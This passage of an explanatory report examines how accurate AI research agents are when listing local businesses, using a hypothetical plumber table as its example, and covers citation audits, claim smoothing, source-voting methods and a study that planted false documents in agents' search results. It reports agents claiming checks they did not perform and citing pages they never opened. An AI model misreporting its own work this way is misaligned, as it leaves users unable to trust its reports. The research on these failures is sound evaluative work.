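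VOYGR's test shares this weakness. It used 345 prompts about places in more than 50 cities, and Gemini judged the answers with the help of Google Search and Google Maps. Gemini also had the lowest rate of serious errors (places that were invented, closed or in the wrong location), at 1.6 per cent. Access to Google Maps may have improved its answers, but if Maps still lists a closed café as open, Gemini can recommend the café and then mark its own recommendation as correct. VOYGR also says that technical limits forced it to run some checks without the planned search tools.

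Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* shows how much a score can change when only the reference standard changes. Seer, a marketing agency that sells services for appearing in AI answers, asked seven AI systems 178 questions about the phone numbers of large brands such as Chase Bank. It scored the numbers in three ways:

| What counted as correct | Share of numbers that matched |
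|---|---|
| The number on the brand's Google profile | 27% |
| A number on the brand's customer service pages | 64% |
| A number on the page the AI system cited | 93% |

The title uses the middle figure, but 36 per cent of the numbers weren't necessarily useless. Seer suggests that Google profiles often list a corporate office while the AI systems give a customer service line. The hotel company IHG has several numbers, and Seer accepts that they may all reach it. The 93 per cent means that the systems usually copied a number from somewhere, possibly an outdated page.

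Seer also ranks the systems, with scores from 68 per cent for ChatGPT to 89 per cent for Gemini. The overall figure of 64 per cent must come from a different measure or a different set of answers, because an average can't be lower than the lowest score.

Results for national brands' phone numbers may be a poor guide to results for plumbers' numbers. A bank can have dozens of working numbers, so one that doesn't match the study's reference often belongs to a different department. A plumber may have only one or two, and if the number in the table belongs to someone else, whoever answers can't put the caller through.

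Small firms also get less attention online, especially outside cities. Birdeye, which sells software for managing business listings, ran more than 2,400 searches in 2025 for dentists, healthcare providers, restaurants and self-storage. The searches covered urban, suburban and rural Illinois, according to Near Media's *Search Beats AI, Google 'Gaslighting,' Double Pack, GBP Slackers*. Google and Bing did best, followed by Yelp and ChatGPT. The AI systems made errors that the search engines didn't, including inventing listings and returning businesses far from the searcher.

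Birdeye's article describes AI systems listing closed clinics and restaurants as open and confusing general dentists with orthodontists. It gives no overall error rate and doesn't explain how Birdeye determined that a clinic had closed. Birdeye found more problems in suburban and rural areas, which it attributes to a shortage of online information. That shortage would also make the reference data worse, so a rural error rate is probably harder to trust than an urban one.

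### Better results, and people who know the answer

WebMax Canada (2026) reports much higher accuracy. The company, which sells web design and AI-visibility services, prepared an answer key for 16 Canadian businesses and then questioned four AI assistants about them in August 2026. Of the scorable facts each assistant supplied, Claude got 100 per cent right, ChatGPT 99.2 per cent and Gemini 96.9 per cent, and all three left very few blank. Augure, a Canadian assistant, got 93.8 per cent right but supplied only 17.8 per cent of the facts, in part because its searches often failed.

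Preparing the answers beforehand was good practice because it stops researchers from changing the key to fit a plausible reply. But 16 businesses is a very small sample, and WebMax hasn't named them, so outsiders can't repeat the checks. The businesses didn't review the research either. If the answer key came from public pages, an assistant could score 100 per cent by finding the same pages, even if they were wrong.

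The assistants did worse when public sources disagreed. WebMax identified such conflicts for seven of the businesses, for example two different addresses. ChatGPT scored 92.9 per cent for pointing out or preserving the conflict, Claude 64.3 per cent and Gemini 28.6 per cent. An assistant can therefore do well on settled facts and still give one of two conflicting addresses without warning the user.

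Seer Interactive had a better answer key when it tested what AI systems said about Seer itself, because the company is the primary source for its own details. In its *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* (2026), Claude had the lowest raw accuracy of six systems. Nearly all of the gap came from questions Claude declined to answer, and it was 98 per cent accurate on the rest. In a table of plumbers, the same behaviour would leave some cells empty and few wrong. How good that result is depends on whether the researcher scores a blank as an error.

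*The AI brand misinformation report*, from Searchable, is the study that comes closest to asking the businesses themselves. Searchable showed its users what AI systems had stated about their companies, and employees marked each claim as correct or incorrect. By late July 2026, people at 1,704 companies had reviewed 32,556 claims and marked 9.2 per cent as incorrect.

| Type of fact | Marked false |
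|---|---|
| Pricing | 13.5% |
| Products and services | 8.6% |
| Location and coverage | 4.8% |
| Awards and certifications | 3.4% |

An employee can recognise an old price even if every page on the web repeats it, so the study is more informative about prices than one based on public records. However, many of the companies sell software or professional services, and few may resemble local businesses such as plumbers.

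The companies in the sample had also chosen to use a product designed to find AI errors, and those with visible problems may have been more likely to sign up. Employees can be mistaken, or reject a true statement because it is unflattering.

Empirank could confirm only 19 per cent of accreditation claims, but employees marked just 3.4 per cent of claims about awards and certifications as false. Many of the claims that Empirank could not confirm may therefore be true. This is weak evidence, though, because the businesses were different, and a company has little reason to dispute a claim that wrongly credits it with an award.

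Searchable also reports that 75 per cent of the companies that reviewed at least 20 facts found a false one. If errors were spread evenly across companies, an error rate of 9.2 per cent would have led at least 85 per cent of them to find one. Errors therefore seem to be concentrated in some companies, much more so than in the Empirank audit.

### A database in which every answer is known

*LocalSearchBench* judges answers against a frozen database of Chinese merchants, which avoids disputes about what is correct. The benchmark first appeared in December 2025, and several of its authors work at Meituan, the Chinese delivery and local-services company that supplied the original records.

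The benchmark has 900 multi-step questions. A question might ask for one place and then for a restaurant that fits with it, so an early mistake spoils the rest. An agent can search the merchant database and the web, and another AI model judges whether its answer meets every condition on a checklist.

In the version He and colleagues published in August 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, at 35.6 per cent, followed by GLM-4.6 at 32.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 32.3 per cent. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

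If each question had three steps and an agent completed each step correctly 71 per cent of the time, it would answer about 36 per cent of the questions correctly. So a score of 35.6 per cent doesn't mean that 64.4 per cent of the facts about merchants were wrong.

Experts examined the 580 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 failed in one run. They attributed 39 per cent of the failures to poor use of the search tools, 31 per cent to a lack of planning, 19 per cent to irrelevant material in long search results, and 12 per cent to search queries that omitted important conditions. Stale merchant records are not among the causes because answers were checked against a frozen database, so recommending a restaurant that has since closed would not count as an error.

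Web search helped three leading models find suitable merchants, raising their correctness scores by about 9 percentage points on average. It also lowered their scores by about 3 points on faithfulness, which measures whether the evidence an agent retrieved supports what it wrote.

The database also contains details that were never true of any merchant. The original records had 12 fields, many incomplete, and an AI model expanded them to 29, following instructions to produce a "reasonable" set of opening hours and a landline number with seven or eight digits. Another model then rewrote the names and phone numbers, and the quality check for phone numbers tested only their format.

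Every agent uses the same database, so He and colleagues can still compare how well agents search, plan and combine conditions despite these invented details. But their results can't show how often an agent gives a phone number that works, because a merchant's real number wouldn't match the one in the database.

### Nobody reports calling the businesses

None of these studies reports phoning the businesses to check the answers. Searchable's employee reviews and Seer's test of its own details drew on people inside the companies, while the other studies relied on web pages, registers, profiles, databases or answer keys. Any of these checks can count a right answer as wrong or a wrong answer as right.

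| Reference standard | A right answer it may reject or leave unsettled | A wrong answer it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Google's listings and web checks (Pitenin) | A new café that few websites mention | A closed café that still appears as open |
| Google Business Profile (Insites) | A call-tracking number that reaches the firm | An old number that the profile also shows |
| Customer service pages (Seer Interactive) | A working number for another department | A disconnected number still on the page |
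| Employees' judgement (Searchable) | An accurate but unflattering statement | An award the company never won |
| Fixed merchant database (He and colleagues) | A merchant's real phone number | An invented number that matches the database |

These mistakes don't necessarily cancel out. Call-tracking numbers make AI systems look less accurate than they are, while outdated records make them look more accurate when the researcher and the AI system both use those records. Without calling the businesses, nobody knows which effect is larger, so a reader can't simply apply the error rates in these studies to a table of 40 plumbers.

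Published records can also be wrong about facts such as whether a plumber offers emergency service. If he stopped offering it last year but his website still lists it, checking an agent's claim that he offers it against the site would wrongly confirm the claim.

Insites could have resolved much of the uncertainty about phone numbers by calling a random sample of a few hundred of its 10,000 businesses, as researchers have done with directories of doctors. Where ChatGPT and the profile gave different numbers, the caller could try both. The sample would also have to include businesses where the two numbers matched, since both sources could list the same dead number.

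## What citations and the agent's own account of its work can show

Suppose the table lists one of the 40 plumbers as "licensed" and cites a web page. The link makes the claim look checked, but a reader who wants to rely on it needs to test four things.

| Test | How the licence claim can fail | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The page exists | The link gives an error, because the page has gone or the model made up the address | Whether the page mentions a licence |
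| The page contains the claim | It praises the plumber's work but has nothing about a licence | Whose licence it is, and whether it has expired |
| The page is about this plumber, and current | It lists a namesake in the next town, or a licence that ran out in June | Whether the page was right in the first place |
| The page is correct | A directory printed "licensed" because the plumber ticked a box | Whether the licence will still be valid next month |

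When an agent cites a page about a plumber, opening the link is usually enough to check that the page exists and contains the claim. To match the page to the plumber, the reader also needs an address or a licence number, and a date. Reading a directory page more closely can't show whether the directory was right. If the page belongs to the licensing board, a current entry for the right plumber is almost enough to confirm the licence, because the board is the primary source.

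Researchers have tested agents on most of these points, though almost always with general research questions.

### Links that lead nowhere

A dead link may once have led to a real page, or the model may have invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to distinguish the two cases. The researchers tried the addresses that ten AI models and agents from 2025 had cited in answers to 100 research questions. If an address failed and the archive had no copy from any date, they counted it as invented.

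Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the addresses failed and 3 to 13 per cent counted as invented. The abstract gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.

The two web-research agents among the ten show that citing more sources does not guarantee better ones. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per question, of which 18.5 per cent failed and 13.3 per cent counted as invented. OpenAI's cited 41, of which 10.1 per cent failed and 3.5 per cent counted as invented, so about two thirds of its dead links had once led to real pages.

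The figures for invented addresses are harder to apply to local businesses. A real page that the archive never saved counts as invented once the page goes offline, and a plumber's three-page website is probably more likely to be missing from the archive than a newspaper article. Sites that block automated visitors are less of a problem, because Rao and colleagues excluded addresses that returned the standard refusal code. A check with a browser found that 99.7 per cent of the excluded addresses were live.

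Dead links are easy to prevent. When the researchers gave three models a small program for testing their links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1 per cent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also ran the program but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5 per cent of its final links didn't work. Several dead links in a table of plumbers suggest that nobody ran such a test, or that the agent ignored the result.

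### Pages that don't contain the claim

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether working links supported the claims attached to them. Four commercial agents wrote investment reports on large US companies, and a language model compared each claim with the page the report cited for it.

| Agent | Cited page supports the claim | Claim isn't on the cited page | Link couldn't be checked |
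|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

The agents ran on 2025 models, so current agents may do better. The task is closer than most to compiling the plumber table, because the reports consist of facts about named businesses. All four agents did worse on numerical claims than on descriptive ones, and phone numbers, hours and call-out fees are all numerical. For Perplexity, the cited page supported 74 per cent of the numerical claims and 89 per cent of the descriptive ones.

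The last column covers links that were inaccessible or too general, or that led to pages whose content changes. A link to a licensing board could easily end up there if it opens a blank search form instead of the plumber's record, because the reader would then have to repeat the search.

Many web-research agents are made up of several agents working together, and a citation can go wrong as they pass material along. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

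To find where an error began, a language model compared a faulty sentence with the material the orchestrator had received. If that material supported the sentence and the citations matched, the model went back one step and repeated the comparison, until it found the mistake or reached the original page.

On 20 research tasks, the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, had 58.7 per cent of the sentences that needed a citation supported by the sources it cited, compared with 7.1 per cent for the worst system. The orchestrator was the origin of 84.7 per cent of AI-Q's errors. About 31 per cent of all AI-Q's errors were statements that went beyond the material. The rest were citation errors, such as a missing source for a statement that the notes supported.

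The searcher was most reliable when it copied from one page. In AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of its extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62 per cent of the sentences it wrote to summarise all the results of a search. In a test with 50 tasks, Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the single-page extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent.

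The study left out table cells, so none of these rates applies directly to the plumbers. A phone number comes from one page, so it should be easier to cite than a sentence that combines several sources. But if the researcher summarises ten plumbers' pages in one note and the orchestrator fills ten rows from it, a number can end up in the wrong row. Users can guard against this by asking for the exact words from the page beside each claim. The agent might still invent the quotation, but anyone can search the page for it.

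### Claims that go further than their sources

Suppose a plumber's website lists "emergency call-outs for existing customers, Monday to Saturday", and the table has "yes" under emergency service. The page mentions emergency service, but the plumber doesn't offer it to new customers or on Sundays.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies a similar problem in longer reports. The researchers call a claim "smoothed" if it combines several pieces of evidence, some of which support it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. To detect this, one AI agent searches the cited pages for evidence that supports a claim, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it. A language model then scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

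The researchers tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. In every case, at least 22 per cent of claims scored 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was between 85 and 93 per cent. These rates may be too high, because a person who scored a sample of the same claims agreed with only 62 per cent of the scores of 3 or more.

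A table of single facts can also lose conditions, though the rates don't apply to it. A column that allows only "yes" or "no" has no room for "existing customers only", and "from £60" may become "£60" in a column for the call-out fee. An extra column for conditions would help.

Better instructions can help too, provided the agent has the full pages. When the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the complete text of its sources and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed claims fell from 61 to 25 per cent. The full text alone made little difference, and the instructions alone helped less than the two together.

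### Pages that are wrong

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle false pages. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents that supported it. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source systems, each of which ran on three models.

None of the reports reached the false conclusion when no false document was present, but an average of 54.7 per cent did when there was one. The number of false documents and their position in the search results made little difference. Timing mattered much more. The rate was 85.5 per cent when the documents reached the agent just before it wrote the report, about twice as high as when they arrived at the start.

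Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including these three, had classified as misleading when asked to check them with a web search. A model that can spot a false page when asked to check it may therefore still miss it while writing a report.

In one of the systems, the researchers told the agent to verify important claims and had a second agent check the finished report. With both remedies in place, the rate fell from 60–76 per cent to 15–62 per cent, depending on the model.

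A directory entry may be less persuasive than these documents. False documents that looked like research papers misled the open-source agents in 61 per cent of reports, compared with 37.5 per cent for social media posts. Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files, adopted the false conclusion in 54 per cent of reports when the documents were attributed to a prestigious institution and in 8 per cent when they were attributed to an obscure one.

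But wrong details about a plumber are also harder to refute than these conclusions, which Zhu and colleagues could all disprove using authoritative sources.

### What an automated checker can settle

Some agents specialise in checking reports, such as the one Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built for scientific claims in *DeepFact*. It reads the whole report to understand a claim in context, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It goes back to each document with detailed questions, in case the summary left out something important. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it searches again until it can reach a verdict or uses up its budget.

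DeepFact's checker agreed with the reference labels on 83.4 per cent of 621 claims when running on GPT-4.1, and reached 87.2 per cent with the newer GPT-5. The best of four older checkers, which rely mainly on short search extracts, reached 58.5 per cent, no better than the roughly 59 per cent that approving every claim would have scored.

Specialists with doctoral-level training provided the reference labels. Some of the claims had known answers, and most of those had been deliberately altered to be false. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of the claims with known answers correctly. After they reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of three AI checkers in turn and revised their labels, the figure rose to 90.9 per cent.

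Two of those three checkers were versions of DeepFact's own, so DeepFact's checker helped determine the answers it was scored against. When the specialists had been right and a checker was wrong, they still kept their answer about five times in six. Even so, the 83.4 per cent figure may be somewhat too high.

At the study's price of $1.16 per claim, the plumber table would cost:

240 × $1.16 = $278

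Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the price to 21 cents per claim, or about $50 for the table, but lowers accuracy to 76.3 per cent. Neither accuracy figure would necessarily hold for claims about plumbers. A checker of scientific claims can look for a paper that settles the claim, but a checker of local facts would search the same directories as the agent and might find the same outdated phone number.

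DeepFact's scoring also merges two verdicts that a user of the table needs to keep apart. The reference labels distinguish contradicted claims from inconclusive ones, but the test counts both as "unsupported". For the licence, the difference looks like this:

| What the checker finds | Verdict | DeepFact's scored class | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board lists a current licence | Confirmed | Supported | Keep the claim |
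| The board lists a licence that lapsed in June | Contradicted | Unsupported | Remove "licensed" and ask whether he has renewed |
| The board has no entry under the firm's trading name | Unsupported | Unsupported | Ask for the licence number |

Because the last two rows are merged into one class, a checker could confuse them every time and still get a perfect score. A user who removed every plumber in that class would lose properly licensed people who registered under another name, while one who treated the whole class as merely uncertain might hire someone whose licence had lapsed.

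Grouping contradicted claims with claims that lack evidence is less of a problem for a reader of scientific reports, who may want to remove a doubtful claim either way. With local businesses, missing evidence is so common that the grouping can make contradicted claims hard to find. In Empirank's audit, it would have mixed 24 contradicted claims with 479 that only lacked evidence.

Haque and colleagues separate links that nobody could check from pages that don't contain the claim, but they put pages that give a different number in the same class as pages that give none. A checker for local facts should record these last two cases separately, because a different number on the plumber's own site is a reason to correct the table, while a missing number is a reason to phone him.

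### When an agent writes "I verified this"

An agent may also describe its own work, as in "I verified each licence with the licensing board". The language model generates that sentence the same way it generates any other, so it can do so even if the agent never visited the board's website. To check the claim, the reader needs the log, where the software running the agent records each search, each page fetched and the text returned.

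| Sentence in the report | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| "Number taken from the plumber's website" | A fetch of that site, with the number in the returned text |
| "Licence verified with the board" | A search of the board's register for this plumber, and the record it returned |
| "Confirmed by two sources" | The claim in text from two different sites |
| "Called to confirm the fee" | A call to the plumber's number, ideally with a recording |

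If an action the agent reports is missing from a complete log, the agent didn't carry it out in that run. If the action is there, the log proves only that the agent received certain text at a certain time. The model may have misread that text, or the service may have supplied an old copy of the page.

In logged runs, agents have cited many pages without opening them. Singha Roy and colleagues examined 65 reports from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 65 from Claude Sonnet 5. Luna had opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19 per cent), and Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2 per cent). In about two thirds of the reports, the agent had opened none of its sources. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters.

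A reader who sees a citation will probably assume that the agent read the page, but in these reports it usually had not. The cited claim may still be right, since a 585-character extract can easily contain a plumber's phone number. However, the extract can also end before the licence's expiry date.

Hirsch and colleagues found another misleading kind of citation in reports from the system MS-Agent, which sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. If such a note reads "licence confirmed", a reader who follows the citation finds only the agent's own claim.

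None of these studies looked for more blatant false reports, such as an agent claiming to have made a phone call that never took place. Comparing the report with the log would expose these too.

Asking the agent to check its work again doesn't replace the log. Ding and colleagues warn that self-criticism doesn't guarantee an independent check, citing ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work. A second check is more useful if the agent fetches the licensing board's page again and records the result.

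Users may also see a short list of steps in place of the full log. This list is useful evidence if the software generated it from recorded actions, but if the language model wrote it, it is part of the agent's own account.

### Whether readers open the sources

Citations help only if somebody opens them. MediaPost's *Yelp Survey Finds Most Use AI Search, Few Trust It* describes a survey of 2,202 US adults that Yelp commissioned from the polling company Morning Consult in February 2026. Yelp publishes customer reviews, so it benefits if people want AI answers to be backed by reviews.

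According to PPC Land's *Only 15% of users trust AI search results, Yelp study finds* (2026), 65 per cent of respondents had used an AI search tool in the previous six months, but only 15 per cent trusted such tools "a lot". Localogy's *Yelp Quantifies AI's Trust Gap* (2026) adds that 63 per cent said they double-check the results against other trusted sources, such as news or review sites, which people can do without opening the pages the AI system cited.

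Yext, which sells services for making brands visible in search, asked AI users whether they click through to the cited sources. Its *2026 Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026) puts the share who do at 42 per cent, while its *Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026) gives 52 per cent. The two reports also differ on how many people search Google afterwards or visit the business's website, so they may describe different groups of respondents.

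These are all self-reported habits. Someone who opened one source last month can truthfully say they click through, but that doesn't show how many of 240 links they would open. Counting clicks would be better evidence. Cloudflare's count of the pages AI companies collect for each visitor they send back suggests that clicks are rare, but it also depends on how many pages the companies collect.

There is better evidence that people like to see sources. Near Media's *Local AI Trust, CTRs Up, Commodity Content, Agentic Search Vision* reports that the Yelp survey showed people sample AI answers about restaurants and about heating and cooling firms, and that they preferred answers with sources and reviews to plain text. But the preferred answers also had booking tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of citations. People who like seeing a source also may not open it. If citations make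 an answer more attractive but few people open them, a bad citation could lead people to trust a claim more than they should.

The letting agent could open all 240 links in the plumber table in two hours, at 30 seconds each. Phoning all 40 plumbers would take twice as long. The 40 licence links alone would take 20 minutes, and errors in the licence claims are the ones tenants are least likely to discover for themselves.

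## What agreement between sources, runs and models can show

Opening a cited page shows whether the agent copied it correctly. Comparing several pages about the same plumber might also show whether the cited page is right, without anyone having to call. Statisticians have developed many methods for this, including some that weigh sources against one another and some that estimate an error rate without any known correct answers. All of them depend on errors in different sources being independent.

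### Five listings against one

Suppose five directories list a plumber as open for business and a sixth lists him as closed. Assume that each directory is right 80 per cent of the time, and that the user considered "open" and "closed" equally likely before looking at them.

If the plumber is open, a directory lists him as open with a probability of 0.8. If he has closed, it still does so with a probability of 0.2. Each "open" entry therefore multiplies the odds that he is open by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each "closed" entry divides them by 4:

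4^5 ÷ 4 = 256

The odds are 256 to 1, or 99.6 per cent, that he is open. But if all five directories copied their entry from one data reseller, they amount to one observation:

4 ÷ 4 = 1

The odds are now 1 to 1, so the user knows no more after reading six pages than before. In cases between these extremes, the odds depend on how many separate origins the five entries have.

| Separate origins behind the five "open" entries | Odds that he is open | Probability |
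|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

The user sees five web pages in each of these cases. Correlated errors, which are mistakes that several sources share because they have a common origin, reduce the chance that the pages are right from near certainty to about 50%.

Directories can also have the same error without copying each other. If five of them each checked the plumber carefully in 2023 and he retired in 2025, all five are now out of date.

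### Weighting the sources and looking for copies

A better vote would give more weight to accurate directories and ignore copies. But judging which directories are accurate requires knowing the right answers, which the vote is supposed to find. Truth-discovery algorithms estimate the accuracy of the sources and the right answers together. *Exploiting Source-Object Network to Resolve Object Conflicts in Linked Data* (2016) describes an early one, TruthFinder by Yin and colleagues, as using Bayesian analysis to infer how trustworthy each source is and how probable each value is.

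*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) describes a method that also looks for copying. It starts by treating all sources as equally accurate. It then estimates which pairs of sources involve copying, calculates the probability of each value by counting only the independent part of each vote, and sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values. It repeats these steps until the accuracies stop changing. The method has to account for copying from the start, because otherwise a widely copied source wins the first vote and its errors are then treated as true.

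In this method, an entry from a source with accuracy A multiplies the odds of its value by:

n × A ÷ (1 − A)

Here n is the number of possible wrong values. "Open or closed" has one wrong value, so a source that is 80 per cent accurate gives a factor of 4, as above. For a phone number with 100 possible wrong values, the same source gives a factor of 400, because two independent directories would rarely make the same mistake.

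The same reasoning exposes copying. Two accurate directories will share many correct numbers whether or not one copies the other, but a shared wrong number is suspicious. Suppose both directories are 80 per cent accurate, and that a copier would take 80 per cent of its entries from the other. The formulas in *Data Fusion* then give these probabilities for a single plumber:

| What the two directories share | If they are independent | If one copies the other | How far it favours copying |
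|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct phone number | 64% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| The same wrong phone number | 0.04% | 16% | 400 times |
| The same wrong "open" or "closed" | 4% | 17% | 4.2 times |

One shared wrong phone number is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a dozen shared correct ones. It makes sense to look for copying in the phone column first, then apply the result to the columns with only two possible answers.

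However, the calculation assumes that an independent source is equally likely to give any of the wrong values. An old phone number breaks that assumption. If the plumber gave two directories his number before he changed it in March, both will have the same wrong number in October, and the algorithm will count the match as evidence of copying even though neither directory copied the other.

The opposite mistake, treating copies as independent sources, is more dangerous. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that detecting copying from shared errors fails when sources copy from a good source, since there are few shared errors to find. Five directories that buy from an accurate reseller would look independent. This would do little harm for most plumbers, but when the reseller misses a closure, the algorithm counts its mistake as five independent reports.

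### Results on books and flights

Dong and colleagues tested their method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, which had 24,364 listings for 1,263 books. They checked the results against the author names on the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Author lists that were right |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
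| Both, and treating similar spellings as partial agreement | 89% |

Discounting copies helped more than weighting sources by accuracy. The study also gives a reason to distrust large sources. Ten bookstores each seemed to be copied by more than ten others, and a vote among only those ten was right for 58 per cent of the books, worse than a vote among all 877 bookstores.

Flight times and gates can change, like a plumber's hours and unlike a book's authors. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared flight information collected from 38 websites in December 2011 with the airlines' own sites for 100 flights. The most common value was right 86 per cent of the time. But where only 50 to 60 per cent of the websites supported it, it was right just half the time, because wrong values had spread by copying. According to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), detecting copying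 fixed half of the errors that remained after simple voting or weighting by accuracy alone.

For share prices and other stock data, the most common value was right 91 per cent of the time, but that figure is less reliable because Li and colleagues had no primary source to check against. They built their answer key from a vote among five popular financial websites, so any mistake those five shared would also be in the key.

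In some of the conflicts they found, the sources gave correct figures for different things. A few flight websites gave the time of take-off as the departure time, while most gave the time the aircraft left the gate. This kind of ambiguity caused a third of the flight conflicts they examined and nearly half of the stock conflicts. Similarly, if some sources list a plumber's call-out fee with tax and others list it without, a vote would reject a correct figure.

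### Restaurants that the researchers phoned

The study closest to the plumber table is *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (2009). Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava collected the Manhattan restaurant listings of 12 websites every week from January to March that year. They kept 5,269 restaurants, each mentioned by at least two of the websites. For 467 of these, at least one website had removed the restaurant or marked it as closed. The researchers phoned all 467 and found that 280 had closed.

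The record of changes made it possible to rate each website on coverage, exactness and freshness. Coverage is the share of real changes that a website picks up, exactness reflects how rarely it makes a wrong update, and freshness is how quickly it responds to changes. TasteSpace and MenuPages were almost equally exact, at 0.97 and 0.98, but TasteSpace scored 0.30 for freshness and MenuPages scored 0.85. A single accuracy score would have hidden that TasteSpace was slow to update but rarely made wrong updates.

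The history also helps to separate copiers from websites that are merely slow to update. The method found signs of copying in 12 of the 66 pairs of websites. One suspected copier, FoodBuzz, wrote its addresses in many different formats and added restaurants that had already closed. The researchers could not confirm these relationships, so the results are better evidence that copying was common than of who copied whom.

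The phone calls let them compare several rules for deciding that a restaurant had closed.

| Rule | "Closed" verdicts that were right | Closed restaurants found |
|---|---|---|
| At least one website removed it | 60% | 100% |
| At least two websites removed it | 94% | 34% |
| Simple vote among the websites | 70% | 93% |
| Weighting by coverage, exactness and freshness | 83% | 88% |
| The same, and discounting copies | 86% | 87% |
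| Google Maps didn't list it | 84% | 19% |

Discounting copies added little here once the method accounted for each website's quality. Only the phone calls revealed that even the best rule was wrong about roughly one in six of the 467 restaurants. It marked about 40 open restaurants as closed and missed about 36 that had closed.

The simple vote also counted a restaurant's absence from a website as evidence that it had never existed, though most restaurants appeared on only a few of the 12. As a result, it classified only 1,192 of the 5,269 restaurants as ever having existed. It would reject a plumber who advertises in only one directory in the same way.

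The results also show why it is unwise to assume that a directory is equally reliable about open and closed businesses. Google Maps still listed 228 of the 280 closed restaurants, or 81 per cent. The figures in the table imply that it listed about 177 of the 187 open ones, or 95 per cent. The effect of a Google Maps entry on the odds that a restaurant was open was therefore:

0.947 ÷ 0.814 ≈ 1.16

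In the example of the six directories, each entry multiplied the odds that a business was open by 4. At 1.16 each, five independent entries would only about double those odds. A missing entry was stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of closure by about 3.5. Another website had already dropped the restaurants in this sample, and Google Maps may have improved in the 17 years since, so the numbers don't apply to a plumber today. But directories still tend to add businesses promptly and remove them late.

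Wu and Marian studied this problem in *Corroborating Facts from Affirmative Statements* (2014), also with restaurant listings from New York. A listing implies that a restaurant exists, and few websites publish a list of those that have closed. A closed restaurant can therefore appear on several websites without any source reporting that it has closed. An algorithm that learns from conflicts between sources can't learn anything from such a case.

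### Asking the agent again

Instead of comparing directories, a user could run the agent several times, or give the same job to several AI models, and keep the answers that recur.

Pitenin also measured how much the answers varied in his Bali study. He compared pairs of lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of venues on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, while two lists of five cafés with two in common score 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, because they name eight different cafés between them.

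| Assistant | Same question repeated | Repeated two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Claude | 0.22 | 0.25 |

For lists of five, a score of 0.45 means that two lists share about three venues, and 0.22 means they share fewer than two. Claude's score may partly reflect a limit of two searches per question, which Pitenin imposed to save money. Rewording the question without changing its meaning made the lists differ even more, especially for Perplexity, whose lists' similarity fell to 0.19.

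Waiting two weeks made no clear difference. Gemini's figure is higher because the later comparison used more runs. Pitenin concludes that the assistants' answers vary by chance and that their underlying preferences barely changed in that time.

The assistants also differed from one another. He compared the 20 venues that each recommended most often, and any two assistants had about 10 to 14 in common (a similarity of 0.33 to 0.54). Only eight venues were in all four top 20s.

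Different lists of good cafés can all be correct, so these figures aren't error rates. But if two runs give different phone numbers for a plumber who has only one, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Disagreement of this kind shows which rows are in doubt.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose the search index has an outdated number for 10 per cent of plumbers, and every run finds it. For the others, the agent misreads the page in 5 per cent of runs, at random. The error rate of a single run is:

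0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5 per cent

Taking the majority of three runs brings the error rate down to just under 11 per cent. More runs will remove the remaining misreadings but can't bring the rate below 10 per cent, because repetition doesn't change the index.

Google's AI gave the owner of Esin the same false closing date on every device. In Bali, each closed venue that the assistants recommended came up nearly seven times on average. A user who trusted any venue that appeared twice would have accepted many of them.

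### Asking a different model

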